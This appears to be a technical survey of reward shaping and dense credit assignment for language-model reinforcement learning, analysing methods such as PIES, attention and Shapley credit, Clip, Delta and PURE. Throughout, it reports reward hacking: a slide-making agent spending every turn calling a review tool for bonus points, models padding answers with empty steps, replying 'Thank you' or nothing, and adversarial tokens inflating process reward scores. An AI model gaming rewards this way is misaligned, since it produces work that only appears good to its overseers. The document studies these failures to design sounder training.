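Harutyunyan and colleagues tried in 2015 to use this form for arbitrary advice. In their method, dynamic potential-based advice, an expert gives a reward R_expert for any action, and the agent learns a potential from it while learning the task. After each step, the potential moves a little in the direction of

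−R_expert + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

This is the usual way of learning a value function, with the negated advice as the reward. They argued that the agent only had to correct for the potential's initial values, so if these were all zero, the best policy would stay the same without any correction.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the mistake in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. The shaped values differ from the true ones by the current potential, Φₜ(s, a), so the initial potential is the right correction only for the agent's first action. This would not matter if the potential depended only on the state, because the values of all actions in a state would shift by the same amount. Here, the values of the advised actions shift more than the others.

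In the 17 × 6 example, splitting the product has a value of 0.8 and guessing has a value of 0.2. Suppose a bad adviser gives 1 point for guessing. The potential of guessing starts at 0 and falls to −1 as the agent learns it, so the shaped value of guessing rises to 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, above the 0.8 for splitting. Once the agent has learned the potential exactly, the average shaping reward equals the advice, so the method ends up adding the raw advice to the base reward, as in the example where the bicycle went round in circles.

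The original experiments did not reveal the problem because they used good advice. Behboudian and colleagues repeated them on a 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task and also found faster learning. They then built a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, γ set to 0.3, and an adviser that gave 1 point for moving away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not converge to the shortest route, and more exploration did not help. A likely reason is that an agent next to the goal earns 1 by finishing, but at least 1 + 0.09 + 0.0081 + …, or about 1.10, by stepping back and returning for ever.

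Adding back the current potential restored the best policy, but the agent then learned more slowly with good advice than with no advice. It had learned its action values from earlier shaping rewards, when the potential was closer to zero. If those rewards raised an advised action's value by 0.3 and its potential has since fallen to −0.8, adding back the potential makes the action look 0.5 worse than it is.

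Behboudian and colleagues' own method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the base reward and Φ from the advice, as two separate tables, and chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. Since −Φ estimates how much advice reward the agent can expect, the advice influences early behaviour but has no effect once ξ is 0. With the bad adviser in the multiplication example, an agent that already knew the true values would guess until ξ fell below 0.6 and split from then on.

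PIES found the shortest route on the small grid even with bad advice. With good advice it learned faster than an agent without advice, although the gain on the small grid was modest. These results are a little better than a designer could expect in practice, because Behboudian and colleagues chose C according to the quality of the advice. The best values on the small grid were 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, and a designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose between them. Under the 1999 theorem, potential-based shaping keeps the same best policy throughout training. PIES recovers that policy by removing the advice, so a run that stops before ξ reaches zero may still follow bad advice.

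In text generation, the state after a token contains that token, so a potential over states and actions is a rating of the text one token later. Its shaping terms add up to minus the rating of the text after the policy's first token. The Delta method for process rewards also leaves a first-step score in the total.

### Normalising and clipping

Suppose an answer's potential rises by 0.4 on one step and falls by 0.4 on the next, so the two shaping rewards cancel. They may no longer cancel if each is divided by the spread of rewards at that step among several answers to the same prompt. If the spreads are 0.1 and 0.4 and the average at each step is zero, the rewards become +4 and −1, which add up to 3 instead of zero. Dividing both rewards by the same number would have preserved the cancellation. DenseGRPO normalises individual denoising steps, which raises the same problem for image models.

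Correct shaping has no effect when ordinary GRPO compares whole returns, because subtracting the group average removes the −Φ(prompt) that every answer shares. This gives designers a reason to normalise step by step, since they have to change the procedure to get any dense credit from a potential. However, most simple changes let some of the potential's errors affect training.

Subtracting an average can also break the cancellation when answers differ in length. For example, suppose two answers have 5 and 10 steps, the prompt has a potential of 0.5, and both final potentials are zero. Each answer's shaping rewards add up to −0.5, so the average over all 15 steps is about −0.067. Subtracting this average adds 0.067 to every step, which brings the totals to −0.17 for the short answer and +0.17 for the long one. The longer answer has an advantage of 0.33 that comes only from its length.

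Clipping limits each reward to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1 and the potential rises by 0.5 on each of four steps and then falls by 2, the model gains 2 and loses only 1. A model could exploit this by repeatedly building up a plausible argument slowly and abandoning it in one line. The *TIPS* variant that ignored all falls in the potential was an extreme case, and it did worse than training without shaping.

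Some programs divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread. Suppose this estimate rises from 0.5 to 1 while the agent is in a state with a potential of 0.8. The agent then gains 1.6 on arrival but loses only 0.8 on departure. The estimate usually changes slowly, so the error per step is small. Bahrpeyma is more concerned that normalising the combined reward changes the balance between the base reward and the shaping, and suggests monitoring the two separately.

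### The slide-making agent

Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter language model to make business presentations. The model researches a topic, writes slides and edits them by calling 14 tools, over an episode of up to 35 turns. An automatic score Q combines checks on structure, appearance and content. The paper defines the reward for a step as

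(Q_new − Q_old) + r_action,

where r_action is 0.01 for a successful tool call, 0.1 for successfully finalising the presentation and −0.02 for a failed call. It describes this as potential-based shaping, which is "guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy".

The guarantee does not cover the action reward. A model that makes n successful calls receives 0.01n on top of the change in quality, and no later term subtracts it. The theorem doesn't apply to the quality changes either. They add up to the final quality minus the initial quality, so they are the base reward divided among the steps, not an addition to a separate base reward.

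After 200 training steps, the model's average quality had risen from 0.544 to 0.724, and it completed 95.8% of the test presentations, up from 70.8%. After 300 steps, it completed none. By step 1,000, it spent all 35 turns calling a tool that reviews the current presentation, and it made no slides. This tool always reports success, so the model earned 0.01 per call, or 0.35 in total, for a presentation with a quality of zero. The average training reward kept rising during the collapse, from about −0.6 to about −0.1.

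The action bonus alone doesn't explain this. Over a whole episode, a presentation with a quality of 0.724 made in 22 turns would earn about 1 point, nearly three times as much as an episode spent reviewing nothing. But the reward function used in GRPO also subtracted 1 point for each failed tool call. Suppose that a call to write a slide fails 10% of the time and otherwise raises quality by 0.1. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.11 − 0.1 × 1, or about 0, while a review always earns 0.01. A training signal based only on the current call would therefore favour reviewing.

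Rescaling greatly amplified small differences like this. Kumar and Arunachalam compared only two outputs at a time, in which case GRPO's normalisation always gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1. A review that scores 0.01 higher than another useless action therefore gets the same advantage as a good presentation that scores 0.7 higher than an empty one.

Kumar and Arunachalam blame the success bonus, the groups of two and the absence of a penalty for drift, but they did not test these causes separately. They suggest penalizing calls to tools that only report on the presentation, or reducing the bonus each time the model uses one. Subtracting all the success bonuses at the end of the episode would have removed their effect on the best policy, but only if training included that later subtraction in the return for each call.

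## Sharing out a finished score is not potential-based shaping

The slide-making agent's quality rewards divided the base reward among its steps. Several methods for language models do this on purpose. After the model finishes an answer, they give each token a share of the reward model's single score. The papers that propose these methods justify them with the 1999 theorem, but it doesn't cover them. A simpler argument shows that the policy with the best total return stays the same, but these methods don't credit each token with the total return.

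### Return equivalence

Suppose a three-line answer has a final score of 1. The training program can give the whole point to the last line, or it can give 0.2 to the first line, 0.5 to the second and 0.3 to the third. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) calls two reward schemes strictly return-equivalent if they give every episode the same total, and proves that such schemes have the same optimal policies. Each policy has the same expected return under both schemes, however they divide the total, so the same policies are best. This also holds when training penalises drift from a reference model, because the penalty is the same under both schemes.

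Undiscounted shaping with a potential of zero at the start and end of an episode doesn't change the episode's return, because the shaping rewards add up to zero. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore treat shaping as a special case of redistributing reward. But many redistributions are not shaping. A potential assigns one number to each state, so a shaping reward for text can depend only on the text up to and including the current step, while a share of a finished score can also depend on text the model writes later.

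RUDDER itself does not use later events. A recurrent network reads the episode and predicts the final return after each step. Each step's reward is the change in the prediction, and a correction at the end covers the gap between the last prediction and the actual return. For text, this is ordinary potential-based shaping with the prediction as the potential. As with an exact critic, an exact predictor lets the agent judge each step by its immediate reward alone. If the predictor is wrong, the total rewards stay correct, but an agent that ignores later rewards will be affected by the predictor's errors.

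PPO with this method had a higher final score than PPO alone in 29 of 52 Atari games and a lower one in 23. The gains were clearest in games with long delays between an action and its reward.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered two attribution techniques that work backwards from the finished episode. They preferred prediction changes because backward attribution uses information from later in the sequence, so the reward for a step may depend on more than the current state and action. It also tends to be noisy. The language-model methods mostly use backward attribution.

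### Attention Based Credit

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the score according to the reward model's attention weights. Reward models for text are usually transformers, which process each token by taking weighted averages of information from other tokens. The score comes from the last token's position, so the weights used there, in the final layer, give a rough idea of which tokens the score drew on. Chan and colleagues rescale these weights so that they add up to 1 over the generated answer. Token t then earns

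αₜ × r,

where αₜ is its attention weight and r is the final score. This costs almost nothing extra, because the reward model computes the weights anyway.

The method, Attention Based Credit, has two versions. The added version gives each token its share of the score on top of the usual final reward, so an answer with a score of r has a total reward of 2r. The mixed version weights the shares by d, the dense share, and the final reward by 1 − d, so the total is dr + (1 − d)r = r.

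To prove that the added version preserves the optimal policy, Chan and colleagues write it as shaping with

Φ(s) = r × (α₁ + … + αₜ),

which is the final score times the attention so far. Consecutive values of Φ do differ by αₜr. But Φ is not a function of the state, because neither the final score nor the attention weights exist until the model has finished the answer. Two answers that share a first line but continue differently will usually give that line different potentials.

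Chan and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. If the model always picks its most likely token, the unfinished text determines the rest of the answer. But a different next token leads to a different answer, with a different score and different weights, so the difference between the potentials before and after that token no longer equals the token's share.

The proof also does not account for the end of the episode. The weights add up to 1, so Φ starts at 0 and ends at r, the reward model's score for the finished answer. The theorem requires a final potential that favours no policy, but r favours policies that produce higher-scoring answers.

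The conclusion is still correct for the total return, because 2r ranks answers in the same order as r, and the mixed version's total is r. But with a drift penalty, doubling the total changes the best policy, as any rescaling does. In the earlier example of a terse, correct answer and a polished, wrong one, doubling would raise the best policy's share of correct answers from 88% to 98%. Chan and colleagues kept the total constant in their experiments, which avoids this problem.

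The two arguments also lead to different conclusions at d = 1, where the usual final reward disappears. The shares still add up to r, so the total return has the same optimum as at any other d. Chan and colleagues write that their result would not hold at d = 1. That would be right if the shares were potential-based shaping rewards, because those alone give every policy the same return.

### Rewards computed in hindsight

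Training programs normally credit a token with the reward-to-go, which leaves out the rewards of earlier tokens. This is usually harmless because the model's current choice cannot change rewards it has already received, so they only act as a baseline. But when the program computes shares after the answer is finished, the earlier tokens' rewards depend on later choices, and leaving them out removes some of the consequences of those choices.

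The following example is our own calculation with invented numbers, not a result from any of these papers. Suppose the model has written everything except the last token. Option x would bring the final score to 1, and the last token would get 0.1 of the attention. Option y would bring the score to 0.8, and the last token would get 0.5 of the attention. In the mixed version, the last token's reward-to-go is

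- 0.1d + (1 − d) = 1 − 0.9d for x
- 0.5 × 0.8d + 0.8(1 − d) = 0.8 − 0.4d for y.

| Dense share d | Last token, x | Last token, y | Earlier tokens, x | Earlier tokens, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

In every row, the rewards add up to 1 for x and 0.8 for y, so x is always the better choice. But once d exceeds 0.4, training on the reward-to-go favours y, because choosing x moves most of the credit to earlier tokens, which the reward-to-go for that choice leaves out. The added version also favours y, with credits of 1.1 for x and 1.2 for y.

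Setting λ to 1 or using a perfect critic doesn't help here, though either would remove the bias caused by errors in a potential. No rewards remain after the last token, and the critic's estimate before that token is the same for both options. Crediting every token with the total return would solve the problem, but every token would then receive r, as it would without dense credit.

Adding 2 to every score in the example also lowers the dense share at which y overtakes x from 0.4 to about 0.15. This shift should not matter, because a reward model trained on pairs of answers learns only the differences between scores, and adding a constant leaves its preferences unchanged. With negative scores, the bias reverses, because a token that gets little attention also gets little of the penalty.

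Dividing the score evenly avoids the problem if all answers have the same length, because the reward-to-go at a given position is then a fixed fraction of the score. Even division fails if lengths vary. Suppose a model can stop at token 10 with a score of 1, or continue to token 20 with a score of 0.8. From token 10 onwards, stopping earns 1/10 = 0.1, while continuing earns 11 × 0.8/20 = 0.44.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem. When a potential depends on both state and action, the reward for one step depends on the next action. They call this reward "non-causal" and note that an agent can't use it directly to choose its current action. The problem can also arise when CoCA shares out an image's final score among denoising steps, or when a program subtracts an episode's average step score from each step. Predicting the final score from the text so far, as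 RUDDER does, avoids the problem.

How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly a token affects the shares of earlier tokens. None of the language-model papers measured that effect. One could measure it by resampling only the last part of an answer and recording how the earlier rewards change.

### What the attention experiments found

In experiments from early 2024, Chan and colleagues used models that are small by current standards. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to respond to single requests. All runs used PPO with γ = 1. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

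| Task | Final score only | Even shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

Chan and colleagues also compared the dialogue models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges pairs of responses. The model trained with attention shares had a 69.32% win rate against the one trained on the final score alone, with a margin of 1.62 points.

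On dialogue, even shares achieved 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain, so most of the improvement came from spreading the reward out, not from the attention weights. Chan and colleagues did not report an AlpacaEval comparison between attention shares and even shares. The attention weights mattered more on film reviews, where even shares did worse than the final score alone. A variant that used the policy's own attention weights, which have no direct connection to the reward, did about as well there as the final score alone.

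With longer reviews, the runs that received only a final score became unstable, and some lost a good policy they had already found. All the dense methods stayed stable, including the one that split the score evenly. Chan and colleagues note that they did not search extensively for settings, so better ones might have prevented some of the failures.

They attribute the improvement to less noisy value estimates, since the error of PPO's value function fell sharply. Part of that fall probably occurred because distributing the score across tokens leaves less reward to predict as the response proceeds. The value function's errors then shrink even if its predictions are no better relative to the reward that remains.

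The x and y example shows that the hindsight problem can make such a method favour the worse option, but in training on film reviews the benefits evidently outweighed any bias. As Chan and colleagues raised the dense share from 0 to 1, the average final score kept rising, and d = 1 may have been the best setting.

### Shapley values

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that attention is a poor measure of contribution. In its example of a film review, the final full stop received a large share of the reward, while important earlier words received almost none. Attention weights are also never negative, so a harmful phrase in a good answer still earns reward. Chan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

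SCAR uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the members could join. In SCAR, the members are the tokens, phrases or sentences of an answer. The reward model scores an incomplete team by scoring the answer with the missing parts left blank. The shares can be negative, and they add up to the final score.

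An exact calculation for N parts requires scoring 2ᴺ versions of the text. SCAR therefore uses an approximation, Owen values, whose computation grows with N². Dividing summaries into phrases instead of tokens also cut 1,000 training steps from 48 GPU hours to 7.

The SCAR proof cites potential-based shaping but never specifies a potential. Instead, it shows that the shares and the remaining part of the final reward add up to the original total in every episode. This is return equivalence, so Cao and colleagues' conclusion about the total return is correct, and their proof avoids the gap in the attention proof. The reward-to-go is still a problem, because an early phrase's Shapley value depends on what the model writes after it.

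To see this, suppose (again with our own numbers) that a film review begins with a phrase that scores 0.4 by itself. Ending x completes a review that scores 1, but scores 0 by itself because it makes no sense without the beginning. Ending y is generic praise. It completes a review that scores 0.8, and scores 0.6 by itself. The Shapley value of each ending is the average of what it adds when it joins first and when it joins second:

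- (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3 for x
- (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5 for y.

In the mixed version, the reward-to-go is higher for y once the dense share exceeds 0.5. Cao and colleagues used a dense share of 0.8 for reviews and dialogue and 1 for summaries. If we counted only the order in which the model wrote the text, x would earn 0.6 and y 0.4, which is the correct ranking. Those rewards are changes in the score of the unfinished text, so they are differences in a potential. The Shapley value also averages over orders in which the model did not write the text, which is how later text affects the earlier shares.

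SCAR performed well in tests. The table shows the trained policies' average reward over five seeds, as reported in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* by SCAR co-author Zhang (2025).

| Task | Final score only | Even shares | Attention shares | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |

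Language-model judges also preferred SCAR to training on the final score alone, in 61.2% of comparisons for summaries and 56.3% for dialogue. This is some evidence that SCAR did more than raise the reward model's score.

On dialogue, Cao and colleagues found that attention shares did worse than the final score alone. Chan and colleagues, whose code they built on, had found the opposite with the same dataset. The earlier figures are averages over all of training, while the later ones measure the finished policy, so attention shares may have sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy. Biased credit could cause this pattern, but so could other differences between the experiments. The reported spread for dialogue is at most 0.01 over five seeds, which is surprisingly small for PPO, so we shouldn't rely too heavily on the exact ranking.

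### Feature attribution

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, use additive feature attribution, which explains a score as a sum of contributions from individual tokens. They try SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the scores of versions of the text with some tokens masked.

Their proof has the same gap as the attention proof. Its potential is a weight times the sum of the contributions so far, but each contribution depends on the whole answer. The proof also describes a different reward from the one used in the experiments. The training program uses a softmax to turn the contributions into positive shares that add up to 1, then multiplies these shares by the final score. This is the mixed version of Attention Based Credit with a different source of shares, so the x and y example applies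 unchanged. The softmax also discards one of SHAP's main advantages, since a token with a negative contribution still earns a positive share of a good answer's score.

Koo and colleagues first set the dense share to 0.8. On a dialogue dataset about helpfulness, the average test reward was 5.91 with SHAP and 5.86 with LIME, compared with 5.94 for the final score alone and 6.24 for attention shares. But a language-model judge preferred the SHAP and LIME models to the model from before reinforcement learning about 54% of the time, and preferred the model trained on the final score alone 48.7% of the time. Koo and colleagues interpret this as less overfitting to the reward model. Biased credit could produce a similar pattern if it happened to keep training from optimizing the reward model's score so closely.

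They then searched for better weights with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next weights. In each of 25 trials, they trained the policy briefly and measured its average final score on held-out prompts. Like the second optimisation loop of Gupta and colleagues, this search uses the base reward to evaluate dense credit.

Combining SHAP and LIME in this way raised the test reward to 6.58, the best result on this dataset. Adding attention as a third source lowered it to 5.74, below the result of training on the final score alone. The search could have avoided this drop by giving attention a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues attribute the drop to having too few trials for the larger number of weights.

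## Exploiting process reward scores in language models, and the repairs

Dividing one final score among the lines of an answer gives a total that doesn't depend on the number of lines. A process reward model (PRM) instead scores each reasoning step separately, so adding its scores to the base reward lets longer answers earn more.

A policy exploits the potential when it earns reward by raising the learned score of intermediate states without improving the base reward. The bicycle agent did something similar by repeatedly returning to the same places. A language model can't return to an earlier state, because each step appends to the existing text, but it can keep adding steps. If step scores lie between 0 and 1 and are summed, an extra step raises the total even if it scores only 0.1. Wang and colleagues warn in general that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or delay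 the ending.

Filler earns no net reward under exact potential differences. Suppose an unfinished solution scores 0.9 and the model adds a harmless sentence that leaves the score unchanged. The sum of scores grows by 0.9, but the potential difference is zero. If the sentence raised the score to 0.95, the model would gain 0.05 at once and lose it at the end, when the potential returns to zero.

### Empty steps on MATH

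Gao, Xu and colleagues ran an early controlled test of summed scores in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024). They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, gave 5 points for a correct final answer, and added rewards from learned models of the same size. In the training data for the process reward model (PRM), a step counted as correct if at least one of eight continuations from it reached the right answer.

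The table shows accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Greedy answers always use the most likely token, while sampled answers draw tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. Training lasted five epochs unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Reward added to the success reward | Greedy (%) | Sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| None | 30.58 | 27.05 |
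| Outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Summed PRM scores, 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Normalised PRM scores, 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Normalised PRM scores, 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| PRM scores with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| PRM scores with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| PRM scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The outcome reward model made almost no difference, probably because the answer checker already provided the same information more accurately. Within one epoch, summed PRM scores cut greedy accuracy to less than half that of the untrained model.

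In one answer about the tenth term of a sequence, the model wrote short steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It then added "Step ready", "Step nothing" and a step with only an emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The answer's return was 146.42, though a correct result could contribute only 5 points. The PRM's low scores for the empty steps were reasonable, but the exploit still worked because even 0.12 was more than the model would receive by stopping.

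Simple corrections for length did not reliably help. Gao and colleagues tried dividing the scores by the number of steps and subtracting a fixed amount for each step. Under both corrections, when they repeated the last sentence of a correct solution often enough, the padded solution received a higher return than the original.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. Let pₖ be the PRM's score for the text up to and including step k, in an answer of K steps. Clip chooses a threshold η and replaces the score with

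min(pₖ − η, 0).

A step that scores at least η earns nothing and a lower-scoring step loses reward, so adding steps can never raise the total. Delta instead gives

- pₖ − pₖ₊₁ to each step before step K − 1
- pₖ to step K − 1
- 0 to the last step, which the success reward already covers.

These rewards add up to p₁, the score of the first step, however long the answer is. The combined method clips the scores before taking their differences.

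Both repairs prevented the collapse, but they improved little on the success reward alone. Clip slightly lowered greedy accuracy, Delta raised it by 0.1 points, and the combination raised it by 0.86. Gao and colleagues then tested the combination on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Compared with the success reward alone, it raised greedy accuracy on MATH by about 0.4 points on average but lowered it on one model. Sampled accuracy rose on all six, by about 1.2 points on average. Gao and colleagues did not report how much results varied across repeated runs, so the rise in sampled accuracy on every model is better evidence than any single difference.

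### What Delta leaves in the credit

Delta looks like potential-based shaping, but its differences run the other way. Potential-based shaping would give step k the reward pₖ − pₖ₋₁, so a step would earn reward for raising the score. Under Delta, a step earns reward when the next step scores lower. Gao and colleagues prove that the reward-to-go from step k is

αpₖ + (success reward),

where α is the weight on the PRM's scores. This holds for every step except the last, which gets only the success reward. With exact shaping and a final potential of zero, the reward-to-go would be −αpₖ₋₁ plus the success reward. The score pₖ₋₁ belongs to text that the model has already written, so it is only a baseline. The score pₖ depends on the step the model is about to write, so it changes which step training favours.

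This distortion is larger than we might expect from the total return, which contains only p₁. Delta deducts pₖ₊₁ from the reward of step k, but the reward-to-go of step k + 1 excludes that deduction, so pₖ₊₁ still counts in favor of step k + 1. The PRM therefore guides every step but the last, which is the hindsight problem again. In the terms used for advice about actions, Delta is shaping with a potential of −pₖ over states and actions, without the correction that would remove its effect on the choice of action.

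Gao and colleagues give a correct answer 5 points and a step's score up to 1 point. Suppose one step leads to a correct answer 70% of the time and scores 0.2, while another leads to one 60% of the time and scores 0.9. Their expected credits are 5 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 3.7 and 5 × 0.6 + 0.9 = 3.9, so training favours the worse step.

Delta also leaves some incentive to add filler, because the last step is the only one without a score of its own. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right whether it finishes now or adds filler first, and that every step scores 0.9, as does the text so far. The table gives the expected reward-to-go for the next step, with the same weights and a Clip threshold of 0.9.

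| Method | Finish now | One filler step first | Ten filler steps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed scores | 3.9 | 4.8 | 12.9 |
| Delta | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Clip | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Clip and Delta | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Exact potential differences | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Under Delta, the advantage of filler doesn't grow with the number of filler steps, but it exists whenever the model could finish. Gao and colleagues tested padded solutions by comparing total returns, which would not reveal this advantage. Their Delta run did not collapse, perhaps because the drift penalty or the weight on success was large enough to prevent it. Clipping the scores before applying Delta removes the incentive to add filler, since no step can then earn a positive score. This may be why the combination had the best greedy accuracy, though the difference was small.

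### Whether the departure explains the guidance

Unlike exact shaping with full returns, Delta changes the expected gradient, so the PRM can directly influence what the model learns. Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards have the same property.

This makes it plausible that Delta guides learning because it isn't potential-based shaping. Gao and colleagues did not test this directly; a direct test would need a run with the same PRM and exact potential differences. Clip only sums penalties for low-scoring steps, yet it had the highest sampled accuracy in the ablation, which suggests that differences aren't essential.

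*Tev* (2026) describes dense progress rewards for agents on long tasks and openly gives up policy invariance. Its reward is the change in a potential that reaches 1 if and only if the final check passes, and the program keeps the final potential instead of resetting it to zero. Any successful attempt therefore outscores any failed one, and failed attempts that made more progress outscore those that made less. This is safer than Delta in one respect, because a high score for an intermediate step can't raise a failed attempt's total above a successful one's. However, a model that never succeeds can still learn to produce failures that only look advanced.

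### Scoring an answer by its weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum with a minimum. People who use PRMs to choose among finished answers often rank each answer by its lowest step score, and PURE, their method, trains on a similar quantity. If step w has the lowest score, the return for step t is

- min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w
- 0 if t > w,

where rₜ is the PRM's score for step t. In practice, they multiply each score by a weight proportional to exp(−rₜ/T) and add the results as usual. The weights sum to 1, and at a low temperature T nearly all the weight falls on the worst step.

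Their PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. In one training example, the model had to rotate a complex number. It wrote three planning steps, which scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, then six solution steps containing errors, which scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. When each step's credit was the sum of its own score and all later ones, the first planning step received 2.54, the total for the whole answer, and every solution step received negative credit. Stopping after the plan would have earned 2.71. PURE instead gave every step negative credit, with the lowest value, −0.32, at the first wrong step.

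Training followed the same pattern. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25 as the model learned to plan without solving anything. By step 80, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The table gives averages for PURE with different rewards. The combined runs had answer keys for only a tenth of the problems.

| Base model | Before training | PRM only | Answer checker only | Both |
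|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

On one benchmark, runs that used the PRM also reached the checker-only run's accuracy in about 30% as many steps. But these averages use each run's best saved checkpoint, so they leave out any later collapse. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4.5 points of the 5-point lead over the checker alone come from AMC23, where the difference is nine questions. The lead on Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing because it appears on four of the five benchmarks.

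Using the minimum can also assign credit wrongly. Suppose the lowest score so far is 0.5. A next step that scores 0.6 gets a return of 0, while one that scores 0.3 becomes the new minimum and gets a return of 0.3, so training favors the worse step. Giving wrong steps negative scores prevents this in the most important cases, but a PRM with scores between 0 and 1 would need a different scale.

### From padding to empty answers

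Summing the step rewards favours solutions with many steps, whereas using the minimum favours those with few, because each new step is another chance to score badly. When Cheng, Qiao and colleagues trained a model with PURE using only PRM rewards, it worked well until about training step 270. The process reward then kept rising while accuracy on the training problems fell sharply. The model had learned to write replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The PRM's input includes only the text up to the current step, so its score can't reflect that no solution will follow.

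An unsuitable baseline caused a related failure. When the program subtracted the average score of other answers at every step, answers with more steps had more subtracted in total, so the model learned to put everything into one very long step. Subtracting a baseline at every token instead avoided this.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found similar behaviour with two public PRMs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest, using only PRM scores as the reward. One of the PRMs, from the Qwen family, is meant to identify the first wrong step, so they scored each answer by its lowest step score. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

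The other PRM, from the Skywork family, estimates the chance of success, so Tiwari and colleagues used its score for the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The trained model wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. To find out how much of the gain was due to style, they had another model rephrase the solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, training raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain.

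These problems may have been too hard for such a small model, so its low accuracy alone doesn't show that it learned nothing from the PRMs. The rising scores still show that both PRMs were easy to exploit. Resistance to one kind of attack also didn't predict resistance to exploitation during training. A search for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of faulty solutions increased the Skywork PRM's average from 0.237 to 0.954. The same search failed against the Qwen PRM, but GRPO exploited it completely within 100 steps.

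Both experiments removed the base reward, so the invariance theorem's guarantee did not apply. In Cheng, Qiao and colleagues' runs, having answer keys for a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent the empty replies. But when they doubled the process rewards, a combined run collapsed at step 365 for a different reason. The answer checker had begun to accept long, repetitive answers as correct, and accuracy dropped sharply five updates later. Giving those answers a reward of zero helped little, because the model learned to produce forms of repetition that the detector missed.

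### Making the scorer harder to fool

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces many high scores for wrong steps to the training data. In PRM800K, a dataset of human step labels, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of solutions are, because one wrong step makes a solution incorrect. A process reward model trained to label each step separately can therefore do well by accepting most steps. On PRMBench, a test of error detection, one Qwen model accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of wrong ones.

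They argue that accepting wrong steps does more harm than rejecting correct ones, and prove this for choosing among many sampled answers. Suppose a fraction p of answers is correct and the scorer accepts every correct answer and a fraction a of the wrong ones. With unlimited samples, the chance of choosing a correct answer approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)a).

If p is 0.3, this limit is 38% when a is 0.69 and 48% when a is 0.47. If the scorer never accepts a wrong answer, the limit is 100% even if it rejects most correct ones.

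The same argument applies to training when a step's credit includes its own score, as it does under Delta. With a drift penalty, the best policy multiplies a step's odds by exp(score/β). If β is 0.1, overrating a step by 0.5 multiplies its odds by almost 150. Under exact shaping with full credit, both kinds of error cancel.

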